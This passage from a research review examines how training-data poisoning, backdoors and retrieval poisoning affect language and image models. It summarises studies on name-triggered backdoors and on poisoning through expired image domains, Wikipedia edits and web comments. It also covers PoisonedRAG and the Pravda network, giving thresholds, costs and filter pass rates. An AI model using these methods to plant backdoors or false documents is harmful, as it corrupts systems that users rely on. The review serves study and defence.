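The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on clean examples, which show the task without the trait. The last two penalize moving away from the original model. Because the task affects the whole prompt and the name is only one word, a small change in the model is enough to tie the trait to the task, so the constant a is much smaller than c.

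At the minimum, a tiny change in M or T leaves the sum unchanged. This gives two equations:

p(θ − T − M) = cM

p(θ − T − M) = (a + qn)T

It follows that T = cM/(a + qn), and that the part of θ left unexplained is cM/p. Adding these two parts to M gives θ. Dividing M by θ then gives the share of the trait that the student ties to the name:

M/θ = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

The table uses the constants that the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

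| Poisoned examples (p) | Clean examples (n) | Match (q) | Share tied to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

Without clean data, the student associates the trait 30 times as strongly with the number task as with the name Michael (c/a = 30). An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so the student shows almost none of the trait. Adding clean lists rules out the task as the explanation for the trait, leaving the name. With only 100 poisoned examples, the term c/p stays large no matter how much clean data is added.

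Measurements inside the models support this account. The researchers identified the change in Qwen's internal activity that corresponds to answering in German. In the student trained only on poison, activity shifted slightly in that direction for every name, too little to affect its answers. In the student trained on the mixture, it shifted about six times as far for the name Michael and hardly at all for other names.

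The regression doesn't explain some results. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, which should not happen according to the formula. The training algorithm also mattered, but the formula does not include it.

### The conditions for strengthening

The experiments support the three conditions that the regression implies. The first condition is a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the share of answers in German fell to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90 per cent.

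The backdoor also needs a minimum number of poisoned lists to work. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones produced some German and 400 produced none. Near this minimum, adding clean lists weakened the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs peaked at 10 and 24 per cent German when there were 25,000 clean lists, and at 0 and 2 per cent when there were 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor survived even with 400,000 clean ones.

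The researchers connect this minimum to batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each parameter update. The backdoor began to fail when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. This can't be a general rule, because the backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues worked with only 250 poisoned documents. If that model used batches as large as Pythia's, those documents reached at most 250 of roughly 124,000 batches.

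Finally, the clean data has to resemble the poison for this effect to occur. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate of German answers fell from 34 per cent to 28 or 10 per cent, depending on who had written the replacement answers. In the cheating experiment, the rate of harmful answers was 16 per cent with closely matching clean data, 10 per cent with general instructions, and 6 per cent with mathematics problems, which was about the same as with poison alone.

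These conditions matter for pooling because contributors often supply the same kind of record. One contributor's data could pass a test on its own but create a backdoor once it is combined with similar data from others. So far the evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models and from a digit classifier. None of the study's experiments tested pretraining, and most used the same name as the trigger.

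### Average quality and the poison fraction

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much poisoning harms a model's ordinary performance. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with different fractions of poison, which contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French. They scored the models only on how well they predicted clean text, and compared each poisoned model with one of the same size trained without poison, at the same point in training.

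The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × α^k

α is the poison fraction, and C and k depend on the model and on how far training has gone. A tenfold cut in the poison fraction cuts the harm tenfold if k is 1, about 32-fold if k is 1.5, and only about threefold if k is 0.5. According to Halder and colleagues, k is near 1 early in training, then tends to rise in larger models and fall in smaller ones.

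Standard theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2, because a well-trained model is near its minimum error, where a small change to the model raises the error only in proportion to the square of that change. To explain why real models depart from this, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They found that how much dilution helps depends on the amount of clean data about each feature of the task. A single poisoned record can overwhelm the clean ones if each feature has only a few, but the poison averages out if each has many. In one version of the model, k is 0.5 when each feature has few clean records and 1 when each has many. This suggests that more data would protect best when it adds clean records on every subject, though it is still a hypothesis that real language models behave like this simplified one.

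The experiments compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so a higher poison fraction also meant a higher poison count. These experiments alone cannot show whether the fraction or the count causes the harm.

### Why a trigger makes the difference

Each training update adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the average error across a batch of records. Nearly every record affects how well the model predicts ordinary text, so clean and poisoned records offset each other in proportion to their numbers. The fraction of records that are poisoned is therefore the natural measure of harm to the model's average quality.

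A backdoor is different because clean data doesn't contain the trigger. An honest article about gardening doesn't show the model what should follow a strange string of characters, so it doesn't counteract the poison. Every record that contains the trigger is poisoned, however large the dataset is, and the attacker needs only enough of these records for the model to learn the pattern. Clean data could dilute a backdoor if it showed the trigger followed by normal text, but an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs.

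Clarke and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reckless financial advice, which tends to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 1,500 throughout. The original model gave harmful answers 4.8 per cent of the time.

| Trigger in the poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Harmful answers without the trigger | Harmful answers with the trigger |
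|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 19–25% | – |
| No | 30,000 | 3–6% | – |
| Yes | 30,000 | 3–5% | 49–54% |

When the poisoned examples had no trigger, adding clean data brought the model back to about where it had started. When they had a trigger, the model behaved just as well in ordinary use but gave harmful answers about half the time when the trigger appeared. Each row is based on only two runs, but the gap is large. The trigger here was an instruction to be malicious, which may have made the backdoor easier to learn, but a meaningless tag also worked in runs with 6,000 poisoned examples.

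Some backdoors do seem to depend on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who poisoned the human ratings that developers use to teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. Their backdoor failed when less than about 5 per cent of the ratings were poisoned. But Rando and Tramèr didn't vary the amount of clean data separately, so the attack may have failed because the number of poisoned ratings was too low, rather than the fraction.

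### False statements without a trigger

Clean data can contradict a false statement such as "the capital of France is Marseille" if it covers the same subject. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on a mixture of true and false statements about 52 facts. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to over 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. True statements evidently offered some protection, although here too the number of false statements rose along with their fraction.

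A model that answers a direct question correctly may still be affected by false training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities and then tested the models' knowledge in a game. The board shows eight cities, including the true capital of a given country and the false capital from the training data. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. For comparison, the researchers trained matching models on true statements.

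The poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 per cent of the time when asked directly. In the game, false training raised the share of boards on which the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than that in some models, including from 88 to 62 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, because a mixture of true and false answers often pointed to a third city.

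The researchers then tried two remedies. More clean training that left out the affected countries did not help. In one set of runs, the number of prompts on which the model named the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the facts, and the poisoned models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons. But they won only 10.8 per cent of the games, slightly less than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4 per cent after the same extra training. The false capital accounted for few of the corrected models' losses, but their yes-or-no answers had become almost random.

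This result comes from three runs of one model. In other models, the extra training hurt performance in the game even when there had been no poison, so those experiments could not isolate its effect.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real piece of misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related offences and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed more than half of them. When the researchers wrote passages with the correct number, 24, but kept the words "arrests for arson", models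 still repeated the arrest story in 58 per cent of answers.

The lasting damage in the capitals game was much smaller when the false statements were added to the true ones in the original training data instead of replacing them. In those runs, correction brought the model's preference for the true capital to 98.8 per cent, and the model won 82.7 per cent of its games. A shared pool usually resembles these runs, since a contributor who adds false records leaves everyone else's true ones in place.

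## How does poison get into openly collected data?

In most of these experiments, the researchers mixed the poison into the training data themselves. Open collection lets an outside attacker add it too. Developers gather web data with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically, and anyone who can publish on a page that a crawler visits can add to the dataset. Collecting people's work without permission also gives some of them a reason to poison it.

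### Images at expired addresses

Hundreds of earlier papers had studied the effects of poisoning by assuming that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so in practice. They examined ten large image datasets, most of which paired each image with a caption. The datasets' maintainers published lists of web addresses instead of the images because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, so anyone training on a dataset had to download the images from those addresses.

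Some of the addresses no longer belonged to the people who had posted the images. A domain name lapses when its owner stops paying for it, and whoever buys it next can put any image at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. It would also have been enough to buy the same share of COYO-700M, a dataset of about 750 million images.

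Replacing a tiny fraction of a dataset's images can be enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, in their own copy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. To see whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains that had hosted the images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used this method, and found none.

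Attackers can also poison data from sites that volunteers edit, such as Wikipedia. Its editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a copy keeps any vandalism that hasn't yet been undone. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could get false edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. The median across 35 other languages was 8.2 per cent. These figures ignore bans and limits on rapid editing, so the researchers consider such high rates unlikely in practice.

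In response to the study, the keepers of six of the datasets added a cryptographic hash for each image. This is a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, so downloading software can reject changed images. LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation behind several of the datasets, computed hashes for its largest collection in early 2023 because of the study. It used them again for Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion images, where they also helped it find and remove 2,236 links to suspected child abuse material. But other groups released three large datasets without hashes after the study first appeared.

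Checking images against their hashes reduces coverage, because it also rejects images that have changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found that, five years later, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have excluded more than 60 per cent of the images still available.

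For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding back each copy while editors check it. They estimate that within five minutes editors undo about 50 per cent of the vandalism they eventually catch, and within a day 90 per cent. A delay helps less with rarely visited articles and in languages with few moderators.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the keeper collected it, so it offers no protection if the page already contained poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how poison could enter pages through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen crawled page would end up in a language model's training data. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved pages from Common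 Crawl, then ran those pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
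| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Together, the three filtering steps let through 5.5 per cent of the comments that survived text extraction. The final figure, 0.13 per cent, is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished dataset.

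The 0.13 per cent is also probably higher than the share an attacker could reach. It includes every page with comments, but in a larger sample only about 23 per cent of such pages let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the total would fall to about 0.03 per cent. Some sites also block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

An attacker may be able to create a backdoor even if only a small share of their pages gets into the dataset, since about 250 documents were enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to post between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 into the dataset, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

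The filters were poor at distinguishing poisoned comments from real ones. They let through 5.5 per cent of poisoned pages and 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. They score each page as a whole, and the poisoned comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference because it compared whole pages, and two different articles don't count as duplicates even if the same comment appears under both.

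Advertisements turned out not to be a useful way for attackers to insert poison. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on saved pages and found no text advertisements, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When they opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read, and none of the text it did collect came from an advertiser.

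### What rewriting and later training remove

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents. A trigger meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7 per cent, although the accompanying harmful text survived in 70 per cent. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Clean data does little against the odd strings that serve as triggers, but rewriting removes most of them, so it could complement dilution.

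The effect of poison that reaches the model may also fade. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a little praise for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model preferred the praised company, compared with a clean model of the same size. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, and measured again.

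| Model size (parameters) | Poison, as a share of training tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |

With 0.1 per cent poison, fine-tuning removed more of the bias from the larger model. That is encouraging, but 1.3 billion parameters is small for a language model, and this poison had no trigger. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether fine-tuning would also weaken a backdoor.

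Before fine-tuning, cutting the fraction of poisoned data a hundredfold helped the small model much more than the large one. The large model was trained on 20 times as much text, so the same fraction meant 20 times as much poison. This fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, although larger models may also learn more from each example.

### Poison as protest

Some people poison data because they object to how AI companies collect it. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are hard for people to see, but an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong association and might draw a cake when someone asks for a hat.

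An image generator may train on billions of pictures, but only a small share of them show any one thing. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that about 100 altered images could corrupt a single concept, and that the number needed grew in proportion to the clean images of that concept, at about 2 per cent of them. With 100,000 clean pictures of hats, an attacker would need roughly 2,000 altered ones. More clean data makes this attack harder, probably because each clean picture of a hat counteracts the poison.

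Nightshade's developers say that companies can ignore artists' requests to opt out of training without consequence. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, said on a University of Chicago podcast that the tool gives copyright "a little bit of teeth". According to MediaNama (2024), the developers aim to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", not to break models. Zhao suggested in Scientific American that companies might then pay for image rights instead of cleaning the data they had taken.

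Many artists have adopted the idea. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. By mid-2025, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style, almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. Download figures don't show how many altered pictures reached a commercial model or whether they did any damage.

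Companies may also be able to clean the poisoned images. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that detected Nightshade images with 99.98 per cent accuracy and removed the alterations. Nightshade's developers had warned from the start that it was unlikely to work indefinitely. Having to screen every image still makes unlicensed data more expensive to use, which was Nightshade's stated aim, but the added cost may be too low to change companies' behaviour.

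Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to computer code full of errors. The group says on its website that it sees machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Futurism reported. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) says the group has five members, some of whom reportedly work for major AI companies. According to SC Media, the group drew on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can poison a model.

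That research supports the project less than it might seem to, because the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues created a backdoor, whereas faulty code without a trigger has to compete with all the working code in the dataset. When the project launched, Futurism could not say how many sites would join or whether companies would easily filter out the bad code, and it reported no measured effect on any model.

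Other groups spread false statements. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers and links such groups to an AI search summary on DuckDuckGo that contained the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim may have come from a web page retrieved for the search, so the episode doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training data.

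Critics doubt that this kind of protest would hurt its intended targets. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the large AI companies filter their data, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer checks, so the damage could fall on their patients and customers. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) finds it hard to see such manipulation as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

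Artists who had agreed to supply their pictures, and been paid for them, would have little reason to poison them. Asking permission would not stop a fraudster or a propagandist, however.

### What filtering and curation cost

Filters protect a dataset partly by making it smaller. In the study by Graf and colleagues, filters removed about 94 per cent of the pages with poisoned comments and about 93 per cent of those with ordinary comments. The poisoned share of pages with comments therefore hardly changed, but the number of poisoned pages fell about 18-fold. An attacker who wants a fixed number of poisoned documents in the dataset has to place about 18 times more than without filters.

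Filtering can remove more text from some groups than from others. An English-language filter discards most text in other languages, and Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that careless filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised groups. Graf and colleagues suggest more selective measures, such as removing comments before training or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. These would keep the main articles but lose some useful discussion. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

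Curation starts from sources that somebody already checks. In *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) collected 38 million images from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and iNaturalist, a site where volunteers record wildlife. For the two volunteer-run sites, they waited two weeks before downloading anything to give moderators time to review new uploads. Their own checks for nudity and offensive material flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images. This low figure is evidence of good moderation, but because they did not test for poison, it does not show that the images are safe from a skilled attacker.

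Meyer and colleagues also store the images themselves, so nobody can replace one by buying an expired domain. Users can flag an image, which hides it until someone reviews it. Storing copies is easy here because the images are in the public domain. It is harder with photographs that are copyrighted or show private individuals, which is partly why other dataset maintainers publish only links.

The finished dataset contains 12.4 million images, while LAION-5B had about 470 times as many. Much of the reduction from 38 million came from filtering for attractiveness rather than safety, as Meyer and colleagues dropped the half that scored lowest for looks. Public-domain collections also contain too much Western and older material, so a model trained only on these images would have fewer examples of the modern world and other cultures.

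## Does more data help a finished system resist false inputs?

Altered images and false documents can mislead a finished model even if its training data was clean. More data can help against altered images if developers also train the model to resist them, and against false documents if the data covers the user's question.

### Why resisting small changes takes more examples

Researchers measure resistance to adversarial examples by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has made the most damaging change within a fixed limit. For small photographs, the usual limit lets the attacker move each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that people barely notice.

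*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple classification problem to prove that robust accuracy can take far more training examples than ordinary accuracy. Each input consists of d measurements and belongs to one of two classes. In a simplified version, every measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, but random noise almost hides the difference. Thousands of measurements together identify the class, even though each is nearly useless alone.

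Suppose each input has 10,000 measurements, the noise has a standard deviation of 6, and the attacker may shift each measurement by 0.4. The learner gives each measurement a weight and labels an input by the sign of the weighted sum. It finds the weights by flipping the signs of the training examples from the −1 class and then averaging all the examples.

| Training examples | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
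|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 52% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

After one example, the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on an ordinary input, because the errors in the weights are unrelated to the noise in the input and largely cancel out. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift each of the 10,000 measurements slightly in the harmful direction, and these shifts add up. Averaging more examples makes the weights more accurate, which leaves the attacker less error to exploit.

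In general, this learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples, where d is the number of measurements and ε is the largest shift allowed (not the privacy measure). With a hundred times as many measurements, it needs ten times as many examples to resist the attack, even if one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any classifier gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong on average.

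The number of extra examples needed depends on the kind of data. If every measurement can take only two values, a classifier can remove small shifts by rounding each one to the nearer value. It then needs no more examples to resist false inputs than to reach ordinary accuracy. This may be why black-and-white digits were much easier to defend than colour photographs. In 2018, the best models had a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent on the MNIST digits and 47 per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

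### Extra data without labels

The additional data does not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for the same example and then tested it on photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10 and used it to label 500,000 similar images from a large web collection. They then applied adversarial training to both sets, which means searching for the most damaging change to each training image and training the model to label the changed image correctly.

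With the extra images, robust accuracy was 62.5 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for the best comparable method without them. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9 to 89.7 per cent. But when the researchers used the same images in ordinary training, instead of a method designed to resist attacks, robust accuracy was zero.

For photographs of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported that unlabelled data gave more than 95 per cent of the improvement from the same amount of labelled data. That makes pooling easier, since contributors could supply images without paying anyone to label them.

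Irrelevant images reduce the benefit. According to Carmon and colleagues, if only a share α of the unlabelled data in the simple example is relevant, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant examples. The whole dataset must therefore be 1/α² times as large, which is four times as large if half the data is relevant and a hundred times as large if a tenth is.

### When more data makes a model worse

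Adversarial training on more data can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) proved this in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* for a version of the example that uses a simplified measure of error and caps the weights.

The reason is easiest to see with a single measurement that averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of 2. The learner again computes the average m of its training examples after flipping the signs of the −1 class. If m is larger than the attacker's limit ε, adversarial training gives the measurement the largest weight allowed. If m is between −ε and ε, any nonzero weight would let the attacker do more harm than the measurement does good, so the best weight is zero.

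As the dataset grows, m settles near its true value of 1. The table shows the classifier's average score on unaltered inputs, as a percentage of the best possible score.

| Training examples | Attacker's limit 0.5 | Attacker's limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 32% |
| 10 | 78% | 38% |
| 100 | 99% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 100% | under 1% |

With a limit of 0.5, more data makes the learner more likely to use the measurement. With a limit of 1.2, a small dataset often gives an m above 1.2 by chance, so the learner produces a useful classifier. A large dataset removes that chance effect, and the learner ignores the measurement. When the limit is slightly below 1, the error can fall, rise and then fall again as data accumulates.

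The result therefore depends on how far the attacker can move an input compared with the distance between the classes. If the limit is above 1, the attacker can push a typical member of either class past the midpoint, so no classifier could label the inputs reliably. Standard image tests allow only changes that people hardly notice, so they are closer to the weak-attacker case. Carmon and colleagues found gains on both altered and unaltered images, which fits that case.

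A robust model may fall further behind an ordinary one even when more data improves it. Min and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Lin Chen and others that the gap between the two can widen as the dataset grows.

### How far data has taken image models

Much of the extra data in recent work comes from image generators. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the leading method, in which developers train a generator on the original dataset, have it produce millions of new images, and use these for adversarial training. This counters a common problem in which robust accuracy on new images starts to fall during training, even as the model keeps improving on its training images. Huang and colleagues used up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10, and improved the results further by making the classifier's internal features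 resemble the generator's. The method needs no additional real images, so developers can get some of the benefit of a larger dataset without anyone sharing more data.

In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this problem, with ordinary undefended models. These were the most robust models listed:

| Dataset | Largest change per colour value (0–255 scale) | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best undefended model on unaltered images |
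|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All three date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. That may be partly why robust accuracy is so much lower on CIFAR-100.

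Adding more synthetic data to the same training method soon becomes impractical. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic images to raise the record for accuracy on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images from 71 to 74 per cent. From a series of smaller runs, they predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. People also score about 90 per cent, because some of the alterations make the original label wrong. Matching people with 2024 methods would have taken about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's best processors. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and model designs. They also found that higher-quality synthetic images helped more.

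Large collections of real images do seem useful when developers apply adversarial training from the start. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on 400 million pairs from the web. It labels 76.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a similar model adversarially on more than a billion pairs from the web. Its robust accuracy was 60.0 per cent, and it still labelled 74.8 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. The best earlier version, a finished CLIP model adapted with adversarial training on ImageNet alone, had a robust accuracy of 42.5 per cent. The new model was also larger and its training differed in other ways, so the extra data explains only part of the gain.

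### What ordinary training on more data achieves

Most developers don't use adversarial training, which makes training take several times as much computation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data helps without it, by comparing 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were changes that people notice but that still let them easily recognise the object, such as shifted colours, overlaid patterns and artistic versions of the same object.

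Models trained on ten times as much data were fooled 3.2 percentage points less often. But models with more data also tended to be larger. When the researchers separated the two factors, ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by only 0.5 points, compared with 12.5 points for a model ten times as large. These figures come from comparing existing models, which also differed in design. Among CLIP models of the same design, those with more training data were almost always harder to fool.

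Careful selection could make up for a much smaller dataset. The most resistant model, a version of Meta's DINOv2, was trained on 142 million curated images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3 per cent of the time. Attacks succeeded slightly more often against the next most resistant models from another family, which were trained on about 155 times as much data.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a model on images with patterns laid over them. The model then handled new shapes and rotations of the patterns, but not new colours. This supports the coverage argument for sharing data, but only for the kinds of change that the data includes. The study did not test the tiny, calculated changes used on RobustBench, against which ordinary training gives almost no protection.

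*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for that weakness. The paper considers all possible images that a network confidently labels as, say, a cat, and estimates how many independent directions they vary in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class vary in roughly 20 directions, but the images that an ordinary network accepted varied in about 3,060. Because the accepted images extend in nearly every direction through the space of possible images, almost any picture is a small step away from one the network labels a cat.

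CLIP had the same fault despite its huge training set. The images it matched to a caption varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and the figure was about the same when the caption was gibberish. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted narrower sets of images, but even those sets were far broader than what people would accept. Training on more photographs may not correct this, because most of the images a network wrongly accepts look like noise, and photograph collections contain almost no such images.

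### How a false document decides an answer

Chatbots that look things up face a different problem, which depends little on how much text they trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation, software converts each document in a collection, and the user's question, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It finds the few documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those documents.

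An attacker therefore only needs to get false documents among the few that the system retrieves. Zou, Geng and colleagues tested this in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) on three collections of Wikipedia articles and web pages. For each of 100 questions per collection, they chose a wrong answer and added five false texts supporting it. The system retrieved five texts per question. They also adapted some of the false texts to match the question closely.

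| Collection | Texts in collection | False texts | Share of retrieved texts that were false | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | Adapted to the question | 96% | 97% |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | Not adapted | 48% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | Adapted to the question | 100% | 99% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | Not adapted | 99% | 100% |
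| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | Adapted to the question | 89% | 91% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | Not adapted | 36% | 57% |

Five texts are less than 0.0002 per cent of even the smallest collection. The attack's success closely followed the share of retrieved texts that were false, but it had no clear relation to the size of the collection. Millions of true texts about other subjects gave no protection, because the system never passed them to the model. The table shows results for Google's PaLM 2, but seven other models, including GPT-4, were also easy to mislead. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may be better at spotting suspicious documents.

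Dilution can still work among the retrieved documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that attacks of this kind succeed only when the retrieved texts include more false ones than ones with the correct answer. Suppose a system retrieves 20 documents, five of them planted by an attacker. If the other 15 all answer the question correctly, the false ones are outnumbered. If only two do, the false ones outnumber them, however large the collection is. Retrieving more documents helps only if enough good ones exist, and an attacker can respond by planting more.

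Zou and colleagues tested several defences, including paraphrasing and a filter for text that a language model rates as improbable, and found them inadequate. The filter had little to detect because the false texts were fluent. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks instead for signs of poisoning in the language model's internal activity as it answers. A system could also write a separate answer from each document and take a vote, much as Levine and Feizi took a vote among models trained on separate parts of a dataset. Voting would limit the influence of one persuasive document, but it would fail if most of the documents that answer the question were false.

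### The Pravda network

A pro-Russian propaganda operation, now usually called the Pravda network, has tested these weaknesses on the open web. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a group of more than 190 websites publishing in many European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), an account of how developers built a multilingual language model, cites later investigations which found that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its aim was apparently less to reach human readers than to get into the training data of language models, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming. A 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

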